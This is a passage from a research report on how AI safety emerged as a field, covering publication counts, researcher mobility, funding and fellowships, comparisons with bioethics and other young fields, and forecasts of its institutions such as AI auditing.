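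Employers are even harder to record than names. For *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024) extracted affiliations directly from 20,549 conference papers because the usual databases were incomplete. The papers contained 25,581 different descriptions of institutions. Software matched 22,408 of these to 2,648 known institutions, but sorting the 1,842 most doubtful cases by hand took about 35 hours.

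Yamauchi and Katsurai needed only two categories, and counted every known institution that was not a company as academic. By that rule, MIRI and the British government's AI Security Institute would both be academic. A study of AI safety needs separate categories for non-profits and governments, or it will miss many important moves.

Tracking moves also requires a rule for people who have several employers or have just changed jobs. *Scientific mobility patterns of Indian researchers* (2025) recorded a move only when the same new institution was an author's only or first-listed affiliation on two papers in a row. This rule ignores brief visits, but it dates real moves late and misses anyone who publishes only once in a new job. The study also left out authors with fewer than ten papers, which would remove most newcomers to AI safety.

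When fellows on training programmes list only their university, the acknowledgements can sometimes correct the record, because fellows often thank the programme there.

Researchers who stop publishing when they join a company are the hardest to follow. Transformer reports that companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI began restricting what staff could publish around 2022. One former OpenAI employee said the prospect of being refused permission to publish affected which projects people would take on. In Jurgens's study, 1,222 otherwise eligible researchers, or 23%, had published no NLP paper since 2021. Jurgens treated them as having left research and removed them, but some may have been doing research their employers kept private. Staff pages and CVs can help find such people.

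### Papers from outside the safety organisations

The three-conference count covers employers and funders but not authors' earlier careers. Its compilers searched the first page and acknowledgements of each safety paper for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and used a language model to check every match.

In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a listed organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available full text (16%) had one. Nine papers are too few for a reliable starting point, but the later years also show a decline. About 600 of some 2,300 papers across all years had a link, which implies a share of about a third for 2019–2025, twice the 2026 level.

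Papers with a link to this ecosystem increased from five to 150, and those without one from four to 804, so about 85% of the growth came from outside it. The compilers estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations, but correcting for this would raise the 2026 count of linked papers only to about 167. They may also have left newer organisations off the list, and papers from those would wrongly count as outside work.

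This growth, like the rising share of safety papers, is consistent with both specialisation and import. Distinguishing between the two would require examining earlier work by the people who wrote the 804 papers.

The ranking of organisations depends on the counting rule. When each paper counts only for the organisation that led it, MATS comes first with 48 papers, followed by Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. OpenAI and Anthropic rank lower. When every author's affiliation counts, Google DeepMind has 107 papers, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51.

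Outside researchers led about 60% of Google DeepMind's papers, with its staff as co-authors or mentors, which suggests close ties between the two groups. The large companies looked more insular in the network of 200 prominent safety papers, perhaps because a hand-picked set includes more reports written entirely by company staff. Mila's count of 46 is probably too high, because the compilers' software sometimes credited it with papers that its members had only co-written or mentored.

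One donor dominates philanthropic funding for this research. Authors credited Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, in 120 papers, the Long-Term Future Fund in ten and the Future of Life Institute in eight. Those 120 papers are only about 5% of the safety papers at these conferences, though some authors who did not credit Open Philanthropy may have benefited indirectly, through a training programme that it funds.

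### How many people work on AI safety

Staff numbers also suggest that most of the growth in papers came from outside AI safety organisations. By one count, technical staff at these organisations roughly doubled, from about 300 full-time equivalents in 2022 to 600 in 2025. Over the same period, safety papers at the three conferences increased more than fifteenfold, from 48 to 744.

Staff in policy, governance and advocacy grew faster than technical staff, from about 100 to 500, bringing the total in 2025 to roughly 1,100. The count covers 70 technical organisations and 45 others, and most of the staff numbers are estimates based on the organisations' websites.

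The count leaves out many people who study safety in ordinary university departments. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that the centre had about 18 technical safety staff, not the ten listed, and that many Chinese groups were missing. The count also overcounts in places. It listed 25 people at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a member of the centre's staff thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

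Counts for the companies vary even more. The 2025 list has 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Olson (2026) made a rough estimate in a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives that estimate as about 373 safety staff at these three companies and xAI, including around 200 at OpenAI. The total is 3.4% of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees. Six months of hiring is unlikely to explain a rise from 15 to 200 at OpenAI, so the two counts probably use different definitions of safety staff.

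As of April 2026, nobody appeared to have published a reliable count for that year.

### What training programmes report

Training programmes have the best records of people entering the field. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from late 2021 to summer 2023. Seventy-two people (46%) replied. Of these, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or control, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and one person was working on AI capabilities.

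The highest qualification was a bachelor's degree for 40% of respondents and a master's for another 40%. Many had probably published little before MATS and would count as newcomers, although these figures don't show what they had studied. Sixty-eight percent of respondents had published alignment research during or after the programme, most often as a LessWrong post. A database of academic papers would miss many of their first publications.

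Tracking researchers through their publications can miss many of them, as a survey of MATS alumni shows. MATS received 123 replies in 2025 and published results by cohort for 106 of them. About 64% of the 106 had published something after the programme, but only about a third had a paper at a leading conference. Part of the gap is due to recent fellows, who had had little time to publish. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply, so the true rates may be lower. The survey's employment figures are of little use here because the categories overlap heavily, with about 95% of respondents counted at AI safety organisations and about 80% at the leading AI companies.

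In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay examined 647 LinkedIn profiles of past participants in nine fellowships. About 80% were still working in AI safety, mostly at non-profits. Around 30 people, or 4.5%, had jobs at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. Clay calls the results directional because they relied on AI tools and quick personal judgements about who worked in safety.

MATS also reports that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. The two figures are not fully independent, because MATS supplied 218 of Clay's 647 profiles. Neither shows how many of these people would have entered the field without a fellowship.

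The fellowship programmes may soon change who works in the field. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and about 120 received offers. One estimate put the number of 2026 graduates from all AI safety research fellowships at 2,000 to 2,500, more than three times the number of technical staff counted in 2025. If half of them publish, newcomers could outnumber the earlier members, and it would be hard to learn how the field began by looking only at its current authors.

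### Moves between sectors

No study has measured how often safety researchers move between universities, companies, non-profits and governments. The closest evidence is the network of 200 papers. People with several affiliations linked its clusters, and most of them had moved in mid-career rather than going from student to a first job outside academia.

Researchers listed with different employers on different papers may be central partly because of how they were selected. Each needs at least two papers in the collection to qualify, and people with more papers tend to have more co-authors. A fairer comparison would include only authors with two or more papers.

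Paul Christiano, for example, left OpenAI, founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center and later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The evaluation group METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, and Transformer reports that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies.

Irving moved from DeepMind to AISI, the British government's institute. He wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that people often asked him about the decision because they were considering a similar move. He left the institute in 2026 but remained an adviser, as he explains in *Reflections on AISI*.

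Some moves are too short to show up in publications. In April 2026, the US Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department picked someone else while Burns was still being hired. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House learned of Burns's job at Anthropic. Chris Fall, who came from the research non-profit MITRE, took over and resigned after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

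People also move between companies and non-profits. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, announced in *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* that Kim would lead it. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers had publicly quit OpenAI and Anthropic in the same week of February. Chang (2026) noted in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* that several former OpenAI employees had already joined Anthropic.

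These people changed employers but mostly kept working on AI, often alongside the companies that build it, so their moves are poor evidence that AI safety broke away from AI research. But journalists cover well-known people and dramatic departures, so we can't tell from their reports which direction of movement is most common. News reports rarely mention junior researchers, such as the MATS alumnus who planned to pause a PhD to join Anthropic.

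Researchers can also change roles without changing employers. In July 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that Johannes Heidecke was leaving and that OpenAI was merging its safety and research groups under a new vice-president. Papers from both groups already carried OpenAI's name, so an analyst would have to use the papers' topics to tell safety staff from their colleagues.

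## Comparing AI safety with bioethics and other young fields

Whether AI safety's mix of converts, outsiders and newcomers is unusual depends on how other fields began. One comparable field is bioethics, the study of ethical problems in medicine and biology. Outsiders built it with money from foundations, and within about ten years it had institutes, journals and influence over American law. But bioethics is a single successful case, so it is a poor guide on its own. To compare fields fairly, researchers need to count years from the same kind of starting event, use the same measure for every field, and include fields that failed.

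The comparison depends heavily on which event is taken as the start of AI safety. Bioethics had its first journal two years after its first major institute opened. The Alignment Journal began inviting papers in 2026, ten years after the Berkeley centre opened but 23 years after MIRI turned to alignment. The 23-year figure is the fairer comparison because MIRI, like the first bioethics institute, was an independent organisation working mainly on the new problem.

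Raw counts of papers are a poor common measure because science as a whole is growing. Singh, Barme and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, covered 175 fields and about 1.5 million preprints, and measured each field by its share of the year's preprints. They also found a way to compare fields that develop at different speeds. For the 72 fields with enough data, they fitted a curve of rise and decline that peaks α years after a field's first paper and has a width of β. They then restated a field's age t as

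t′ = (t − α)/β.

Suppose one field peaks after 10 years with a width of 4 years, and another after 20 years with a width of 8. The faster field reaches t′ = −1, one width before its peak, in year 6, and the slower one in year 12. On the fitted curve, each has completed about 7% of its lifetime activity at that point. In year 6 the slower field has completed only 0.3%, so a comparison in that year would make it look like a failure. AI safety's place on such a curve is unknown, because the method only works for fields that peaked at least three years before the data end, and AI safety is still growing.

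### How bioethics formed

The sociologist John Evans, in *The Social Context of Religion in the Jurisdictions of Bioethics*, dates modern American bioethics to the late 1950s or early 1960s, when scientists thought that human cloning, genetic engineering and organ transplants were close. The public then saw the questions these raised as ones for theologians.

*Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) describes how new procedures such as heart transplants increased the demand for ethical advice. So did scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, in which US government researchers left Black men untreated for decades. Most doctors did not want to spend their time on ethical analysis, so theologians, philosophers and others began to do it full time.

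Muehlhauser had previously run MIRI and was working for Open Philanthropy, which funded the Berkeley centre and other AI safety research. He chose his cases partly because they resembled AI risk research as it looked in mid-2016. A history written to guide a funder may give funding too much weight, although Muehlhauser acknowledges that nobody can be sure how bioethics would have grown without it.

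Willard Gaylin and Daniel Callahan founded the Hastings Center, the first major bioethics institute, in 1969. Its early money came from two individual donors, including John D. Rockefeller III, and from the Rockefeller Foundation and the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency. The centre hired researchers, ran workshops, invited visiting scholars and started a journal, the *Hastings Center Report*, in 1971.

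The Kennedy Foundation paid for the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, which opened at Georgetown University in 1971. Within three years it had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. The *Journal of Medical Ethics* followed in Britain in 1975, and the *Journal of Medicine and Philosophy* in 1976.

The word "bioethics", like "alignment", has a complicated history. *The Emergence and Development of Bioethics in the UK* traces it to a German pastor, Fritz Jahr, who used it in the 1920s for a more compassionate attitude to animals and plants. In 1970 the biochemist Van Rensselaer Potter, who did not know of Jahr's work, used it for a "science of survival" in response to environmental crisis. Neither man used it in its current sense, so dating the field from the word's first use would be wrong.

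The National Research Act of 1974 set up a national commission on research with human subjects and required institutions that applied for federal health research grants to have boards review any such research. The commission's Belmont Report based the ethics of research on respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Its main author, Tom Beauchamp, worked at the Kennedy Institute. The commission finished the report in 1978 and the government published it in 1979, so histories give both years.

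Hospitals followed in the 1980s. A 1983 survey of more than 400 large hospitals found ethics committees at 4.3% of them. A presidential commission published a model law for creating such committees, and by 1985 the figure was 60%. That rise is so fast that the two surveys may have covered different kinds of hospital. In 1988 the main accreditor of American hospitals began requiring them to have an ethics committee or something equivalent.

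Medical schools also began to require courses in medical ethics. In 1972 none of the 94 schools that answered a survey required one, but by 1984, 84% did. Doctors had written no suitable textbook, so teachers used *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, by Beauchamp and James Childress, and a generation of doctors learned the subject in the bioethicists' terms.

In 1998 three American groups merged to form the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities. One of them, the Society for Health and Human Values, had existed since about 1970. Bioethics therefore got its first professional society either about one year or 29 years after the Hastings Center opened, depending on whether the earlier society counts.

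| Event | Bioethics | Years after 1969 | AI safety | Years after 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University centre devoted to the subject | Kennedy Institute, 1971 | 2 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2016 | 13 |
| Journal | *Hastings Center Report*, 1971 | 2 | Alignment Journal, 2026 | 23 |
| Association | Society for Health and Human Values, about 1970 | 1 | IASEAI, first conference in 2025 | 22 |
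| Law requiring review boards | National Research Act, 1974 | 5 | None | – |

AI safety took much longer to reach each step than bioethics did. AI safety researchers had online forums, which bioethicists of the 1970s did not, so the late arrival of a journal is only weak evidence that their community was weak. The lack of a law matters more, because it affected who needed the field's advice.

### What the bioethics journals contain

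In *Half a century of bioethics and philosophy of medicine*, Bystranowski, Dranseika and Żuradzki (2022) analysed 19,448 texts from seven journals. To choose the journals, they asked academics to name the five most important in the field. They received 27 replies and kept the seven most-mentioned journals, because the number of mentions dropped clearly after the seventh. A study of AI safety could choose venues in the same way if respondents could name forums as well as journals and conferences.

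Only 4% of the bioethics texts are from the 1970s, 9% from the 1980s and 11% from the 1990s. Bioethics thus influenced law and medical education while its literature was still small. Some of the later growth reflects publishing habits, since the *American Journal of Bioethics*, which supplied 27% of the texts, prints batches of short commentaries on its main articles.

Bystranowski and colleagues used software to identify 100 topics from words that tend to occur together, then grouped 91 of them into eight clusters. The three clusters about patients and research participants, professionals, and institutions made up 39.5% of the content. The other five, which included philosophy of medicine and ethical theory, made up 37.9%. Of the ten texts most typical of the topic "committees", nine were about American rules for research on people or the boards that apply them. Regulation therefore gave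 bioethicists much of their subject matter.

The mix of topics in bioethics also changed a lot. Between 1976–1985 and 2011–2020, confidentiality's share fell from 4.4% to 0.6%, while human enhancement's rose from 0.03% to nearly 1%. Philosophy of medicine fell to 56% of its earlier share. A field can evidently replace many of its topics and remain the same field, so the rapid turnover of topics in AI safety does not count against calling it a field.

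In *How international is bioethics?*, Borry, Schotsmans and Dierickx (2006) counted 4,029 articles published in nine journals from 1990 to 2003. Three of the journals started in the 1970s, one in the 1980s, and five between 1990 and 1995. American authors wrote 67.5% of the articles in 1990–1996 and 52.7% in 1997–2003.

*An update on the "empirical turn" in bioethics* (Wangmo, Hauri and colleagues, 2018) extended the count of the same journals to 2015. By its figures, the nine journals published about 520 articles that year, compared with 186 in 1990, which is growth of only about 4% a year. Bioethics already had its own institutes, journals and courses, so a field can be independent without growing quickly.

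The two studies also found that the share of articles that collected and analysed data rose from 5.4% in 1990 to 15.4% in 2003, peaked at 22.2% in 2008, and was 17.8% in 2015. Two journals published 89% of these empirical articles after 2003, and most of the other journals published almost none.

Co-authorship is a bad measure for comparing AI safety with bioethics. Borry and colleagues found that 71.5% of bioethics articles had one author, 16.9% had two and 11.6% had more. If the last group averaged three or four authors, 100 articles would produce between about 50 and 90 co-authorship links. The 200 prominent AI safety papers that Thieser and her colleague mapped average at least nine authors, which means at least 3,600 links per 100 papers. By this measure, bioethics would hardly look like a community. Its empirical articles average 3.7 authors, so its network could become denser simply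 because more of its research was empirical.

### How bioethicists won authority

In *The History and Future of Bioethics*, John Evans treats the field's history as a contest between professions over jurisdiction, meaning the recognised right to deal with a certain kind of problem. Bioethicists could seek jurisdiction in four areas: advice on the care of individual patients, research on people, public policy, and wider cultural debate about what science is for.

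According to a review of the book in Commonweal, scientists and doctors had authority over the ethics of their work in the 1960s, but theologians competed with them over the meaning of the new technologies. The theologians won some control, and professional bioethicists later displaced them.

Government officials decided much of the outcome. *Bioethics as a Governance Practice* summarises Evans's argument that officials wanted an abstract body of knowledge they could present as a common morality in a society with many religions. A short list of general principles met that need. Evans argues that theologians left because government agencies had become the final audience for the arguments, and theologians could not argue in the form that agencies required. He rejects the idea that they lost their place because they talked about God.

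Muehlhauser prefers an explanation from Robert Baker's 2013 history. According to Baker, the American Medical Association left each doctor to interpret professional standards alone from 1903 until the 1970s. When courts and legislators wanted authoritative answers, organised medicine had none, and bioethicists filled what Baker calls a "vacuum of moral authority".

The two explanations are compatible, since Evans explains the demand and Baker explains why bioethicists had no competitors in meeting it. Baker's has the advantage of a comparison with Europe, where doctors faced the same technologies but their medical societies kept control of medical ethics, and bioethicists had less influence. In the Netherlands, for example, the medical association negotiated rules on euthanasia with the legal authorities, and bioethicists took no part in any major decision.

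Publication counts would not reveal this difference in influence with doctors and officials. In Borry and colleagues' data for 1990–2003, Britain published 9.2 bioethics articles per million inhabitants and the United States 8.2. A study of AI safety papers likewise cannot show whether anyone in power takes the authors' advice.

Authority that depends on officials can also decline. According to Evans, American bioethicists have lost standing because government and the media now often go directly to the spokespeople of partisan movements. *A Broader Bioethics* (Schwartz 2017) describes forty years of temporary national commissions. One presidential commission ended in 2009 and its successor in 2016, which left the incoming Trump administration to decide whether to have one.

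### AI safety and bioethics, point by point

Outsiders started both bioethics and AI safety. Philosophers and theologians took up problems that most doctors neglected, as Yudkowsky and Bostrom did with a problem that most AI researchers dismissed. But few doctors became bioethicists, whereas machine learning researchers now write most AI safety papers at the general conferences. In AI, the vacuum that Baker describes never lasted long enough for outsiders to take over the subject. In this respect AI safety is closer to European bioethics, where the established profession kept control of the subject.

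Both fields also depended on philanthropy. Muehlhauser estimates that funders spent $10–20 million on bioethics from the late 1960s through the 1970s. If he means dollars of the time, that is roughly $60–120 million today. AI safety has not lacked money by comparison. Coefficient Giving alone put more than $205 million into it in less than two years, although that total covers much more than research.

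AI safety has lacked a legal mandate like the one that helped bioethics. Once institutions had to have review boards and hospitals had to have ethics committees, these bodies needed people to advise them, train their members and write their textbooks. Most committee members had other jobs, so the rules created more demand for expertise than for full-time staff. No comparable law makes AI developers submit each project to an independent board. Donors, companies and government institutes pay for most specialist AI safety jobs, and any of these funders could change their priorities.

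Bioethicists were more independent of the people they oversaw, but not completely. Hospitals employ many of them, and review boards usually belong to the institutions whose research they judge. BioEdge's *Is a day of doom looming for bioethics?* reports on an article in which Evans warned bioethicists that they have few claims to authority when they oppose people with actual power. He contrasted them with engineers, whose authority over the design of a building rests on science. AI safety researchers can claim the same kind of authority as engineers when they show that a model behaves dangerously, but not when they argue about how much risk society should accept.

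The share of research done inside the industry is easier to estimate for AI safety than for bioethics, for which the journal studies give no comparable figure. In the three-conference count, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had authors on at most 10% of the safety papers. They employed about 14% of the technical staff on the 2025 list. Both figures leave out other companies and unpublished work, so the industry's real share is higher.

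The analogy fails most seriously because AI safety researchers often build the systems they study, whereas a bioethicist who criticises the rules for organ transplants does not design the operation. Training a language model on human preferences, for example, may make it both safer and a better product, which makes the researcher's independence harder to judge. The publication record is also harder to interpret. AI safety and machine learning share methods, models and conferences, so their papers can look alike even when the researchers disagree about what to build, while bioethicists and doctors do such different work that their papers would differ even if they got on perfectly.

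In some ways, AI ethics resembles bioethics more closely than AI safety does. Many AI ethics researchers are lawyers and social scientists who examine systems other people built, and the field had its own archival conferences years before AI safety did.

### A specialty that stayed inside its parent

Law and economics, another of Muehlhauser's cases, shows that a field that brings in methods from outside can become part of an older field. Scholars at the University of Chicago began applying economic analysis to law in the 1940s and 1950s. Henry Manne, the field's main organiser, later ran economics courses for law professors and judges, and 40% of federal judges had attended one by 1990. Manne also ran fellowships for economics students who wanted a law degree, and 16 of the 33 fellows found academic posts, mostly in law schools.

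The John M. Olin Foundation then paid for programmes at leading law schools. It and other conservative foundations gave at least $4.45 million between 1985 and 1989 (more than $9 million in 2017 dollars). By the 1980s the approach was becoming part of ordinary legal scholarship. Its scholars published in the major law reviews, and one recalled that an article could go from idea to acceptance in four days.

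Like law and economics, bioethics began with outside ideas and foundation money, but it became a separate field, while law and economics became a specialty within law. One likely reason is that law professors could use economic analysis in their own articles, while few doctors could advance their careers by writing moral philosophy. Machine learning researchers can apply their existing skills to AI safety problems, and safety papers make up a growing share of the papers at general machine learning conferences. This suggests that AI safety research at those conferences is more like law and economics, though the more philosophical work on the forums still looks more like early bioethics.

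### Two fields that stayed small

Cryonics is the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. It began in the 1960s, and half a century later companies had preserved only about 250 people. In the 1980s, Eric Drexler popularised molecular nanotechnology, a proposal for tiny machines that would build objects atom by atom. When the US government set up a national nanotechnology programme in the early 2000s, it largely excluded Drexler and funded more practical work in chemistry and materials science.

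Muehlhauser found that advocates in both fields courted a popular audience before they had done much technical work, and spoke dismissively of the scientists in the nearest established field. Those scientists then worked to keep them out. According to a cryonicist, whose account may be one-sided, cryobiologists changed their society's rules to block cryonicists from joining and threatened to boycott a supplier of storage vessels. Muehlhauser also allows that the ideas may have been infeasible, which would explain the slow growth even without hostility.

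AI safety also reached general readers before it had much technical research, and many scientists were dismissive at first. But machine learning researchers did not exclude the subject from their field. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gave them questions they could study with their own methods, and they could later test the answers on language models. By contrast, cryonicists had no revived patient to show cryobiologists, and nobody has built Drexler's machines.

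Publication records can help detect this kind of exclusion. If machine learning researchers were keeping AI safety out, reviewers at the general conferences would reject safety papers more often than similar papers on other subjects. Accepted safety papers alone cannot rule this out, but the rise in their number makes a general exclusion very unlikely.

### How long technology fields take to establish themselves

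Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment studied ten fields that aim to develop a technology, including fusion power, quantum computing, RNA vaccines and AI. Snodin was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. They called a field self-sustaining if it could attract money and experts "without reliance on a particular small group of people or funding sources".

Eight of the ten fields became self-sustaining, after 5, 16, 16, 17, 19, 26, 26 and 63 years. The median is 18 years and the mean 23.5. The other two, molecular nanotechnology (under the name atomically precise manufacturing) and a programme to reverse ageing, had not done so after 31 and 40 years, though it is unclear from Snodin's ordering which figure belongs to which field.

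Leaving out fields that never became established makes the process look faster than it is. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate survival, includes each of these fields for as long as there are data on it. For each year in which any field becomes established, the analyst multiplies the share of fields not yet established by the fraction of the remaining fields that did not become established that year.

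| Years since origin | Fields still in the data | Newly established | Share still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 16 | 9 | 2 | 70% |
| 17 | 7 | 1 | 60% |
| 19 | 6 | 1 | 50% |
| 26 | 5 | 2 | 30% |
| 63 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

The average wait is then 31 years instead of 23.5. The estimate beyond year 26 depends on just three fields, and the final drop to zero comes from lab-grown meat, the only field left in the data, so the estimate doesn't show that every field succeeds within 63 years.

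If AI safety began in 2003, it was 23 years old in 2026. Half of the ten fields had become self-sustaining by that age. Whether AI safety is self-sustaining depends on the part of the field. Most safety papers at the general conferences have no detectable link to the safety organisations and their donors, so this research would probably survive the loss of any one funder. The training programmes and independent researchers depend much more on a few donors. Unlike the ten fields, AI safety aims to make a technology safe rather than to create one.

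Snodin and Kinniment also recorded whether each of 29 conditions held in each year, such as the existence of a prototype or a network of researchers. Fields with fewer than 13 of these conditions rarely became self-sustaining the following year, while those with more than 20 often did. All eight successes had early prototypes and no opposition from mainstream scientists when they became established, and both failures lacked these advantages. Both failures also had at least a decade of support from funders who accepted a high risk of failure, so funding alone was not enough.

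These results are suggestive at best. The same person judged a field's conditions and the year it became established, usually after 10 to 20 hours of research, and could have picked a year when several conditions changed at once. Some of those years are debatable. For example, in *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining*, Snodin and Kinniment date AI to the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where many of its researchers first met, and lab-grown meat to the public unveiling of a burger in 2013. Snodin also warns that they probably knew of the two failed fields through futurist circles, which may favour ambitious ideas that mainstream scientists reject. Muehlhauser's failed fields have the same weakness, and one of them is also one of Snodin and Kinniment's two.

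### Computer vision as a closer comparison

Comparing AI safety with another subfield of AI avoids many of these problems, because both have similar publishing habits, large teams and rapid growth. Computer vision is a useful comparison because it has long had its own conferences. Li and colleagues counted 28,934 papers at the three main vision conferences from 2000 to 2024, compared with 23,135 at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. The leading vision conference had an h-index of 634, meaning about 634 of its papers had at least that many citations each. ICML and NeurIPS had h-indexes between 300 and 400.

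Li and colleagues' maps of paper content show computer vision moving closer to the rest of AI, even though its venues are so large and influential that it could pass for a separate field. The five subfields had clear boundaries in 2000–2009, began to converge after 2010 and overlapped heavily by 2020–2024. Part of that change may come from the mapping method, since thousands of extra papers will fill the gaps between clusters on a flat map. But the convergence is consistent with the fall in self-citation that the same researchers measured across AI.

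Computer vision was already decades old in 2000, so it cannot serve as a benchmark for how quickly AI safety should have developed. But like natural language processing, it has stayed close to machine learning despite having large conferences of its own.

ICLR is a better match in age. It began in 2013 as a specialist conference on learning representations, the approach behind deep learning, and is now one of the three general machine learning conferences. Deep learning came to dominate machine learning soon after ICLR began, so a new conference is not always a sign that a subfield is leaving its parent field.

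## Forecasting the field's institutions from these patterns

AI safety could become a separate field, as bioethics did, or part of an existing one, as law and economics became part of legal scholarship. Companies, universities and non-profits could also plausibly keep doing safety research in largely separate ways, or laws could create a profession of people who test and audit AI systems. These outcomes can overlap. For example, machine learning could absorb most of the technical research while auditing becomes an occupation of its own.

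### An independent discipline

AI safety already has forums, a conference track, a new journal and a large supply of fellowship graduates.

The field also has wealthy donors. Coefficient Giving has granted $160 million to Resolution, an alignment research non-profit, about 29 times what the Berkeley centre received in 2016. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says $108 million is the base amount and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The grant process took six weeks. Resolution thinks the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's stock market listing may soon bring in far more philanthropic money.

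But a discipline also needs universities that award degrees in it and hire people to teach it, and there is less sign of that. Several new degrees are about governing AI. Oxford University's *New Oxford MSc tackles the challenges of governing AI* (2026) emphasises accountability, public benefit and legal responsibility. Lee and Singleton's *Imperial launches UK’s first master’s degree* describes a course that combines technical AI training with economics, law and governance. *AI evaluation programme*, the web page of a training course, says the course is intended to lay the foundation for the first master's degree in AI evaluation and safety, so its organisers evidently knew of no such degree. AI ethics was earlier with degrees too. Varsity's *University launches UK’s first Master’s degree in responsible use of artificial intelligence* reported that Cambridge's course would take its first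 students in October 2021.

University posts show a similar pattern. U of T Magazine's *A New Chair for the Next Stage of AI* announced a $20 million professorship at the University of Toronto named after Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning and one of the best-known people warning about its dangers. The post is in AI generally. In early 2026, a university in Buffalo, New York, advertised for someone to chair a department of AI and Society, a title closer to AI ethics than to alignment. These are scattered announcements, and computer science departments may be hiring safety researchers without publicising it.

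### Absorption into machine learning

The publication record best supports absorption. Safety's share of papers at the general conferences keeps rising, and most of the new papers come from people with no detectable link to the safety organisations.

Universities are also adding safety to existing programmes. University of Chicago's *UChicago launches new master's degree in applied AI* (2026) describes a degree that will open in autumn 2027, with security, safety and governance as one of its four core subjects. A company called Mace AI is paying for a doctoral student in the University of Virginia's data science school to work on interpretability and safety, according to UVA School of Data Science's *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research* (2026).

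Machine learning may absorb only part of the field. Researchers can study interpretability with ordinary machine learning methods and publish the results at NeurIPS, but work on agent foundations and control is still rare there. If general conferences accept interpretability research and ignore these other topics, the count of safety papers will keep rising while some of the field's original questions remain outside mainstream machine learning.

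### A lasting division between sectors

Companies have the newest models and can restrict what their staff publish. Universities have students and can award degrees, and non-profits can work on problems that neither companies nor academic departments would fund. Each sector therefore has reasons to keep its own way of working.

Pay could reinforce the division. Resolution offers salaries well above those at universities and other non-profits, but says it will not match the equity that leading AI companies give their staff. It also contrasts "academic speed" with the faster feedback it hopes to get from large teams and plenty of computing power. The 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders whom MATS Research interviewed in late 2025 came from funding organisations, think tanks, labs, non-profits, safety businesses and government. MATS did not list universities separately, although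 "labs" may include some.

However, companies are also giving money and computing power to researchers in other sectors. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for The Alignment Project, a fund for research outside the leading companies. Carrillo (2026), in *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK*, reported that the chipmaker would provide computing power worth $50 million a year for five years to recipients including Imperial College London. Such gifts may bring the sectors closer together, but they could also leave university researchers dependent on the companies whose products they study.

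### A profession of evaluators and auditors

In bioethics, legal requirements created steady demand for advice. Laws on frontier AI could do the same for AI safety. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In September 2026, California's governor also signed laws that set up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems and a state register of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect California's implementation of its frontier AI law to affect policy elsewhere in the US and abroad.

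Congress may go further and require independent audits of AI models. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reported that the company supports the FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal law. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) found policymakers, industry leaders and campaigners calling for independent assessment. Support from AI companies makes a law more likely to pass, though they may prefer a mild version.

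New York is building its own capacity to test AI systems. In November 2026 the state launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, two months before new safety and transparency requirements were due to begin, according to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026). SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026) says the centre will bring together more than 80 researchers from institutions across the state to test advanced AI systems. The centre will also train AI safety experts, according to Spangler's *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (2026).

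The centre will probably create far fewer than 80 new full-time jobs, because many of its researchers already work at the participating institutions. Its interim directors are computer scientists from Cornell Tech and Columbia. The centre is therefore evidence for absorption as well as for a new profession.

Accountants check a company's books against agreed standards, but AI auditors have no accepted tests to use. Campaigners nonetheless expect AI auditors to work like accounting firms, a comparison made in Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026). *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Without accepted tests, an auditor can check whether a company followed its own safety plan, but not whether the plan made its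 model safe. A large auditing profession could grow around that kind of checking and publish very little research.

### Signs to look for by the end of 2029

| Future | Signs to expect | Sign against it |
|---|---|---|
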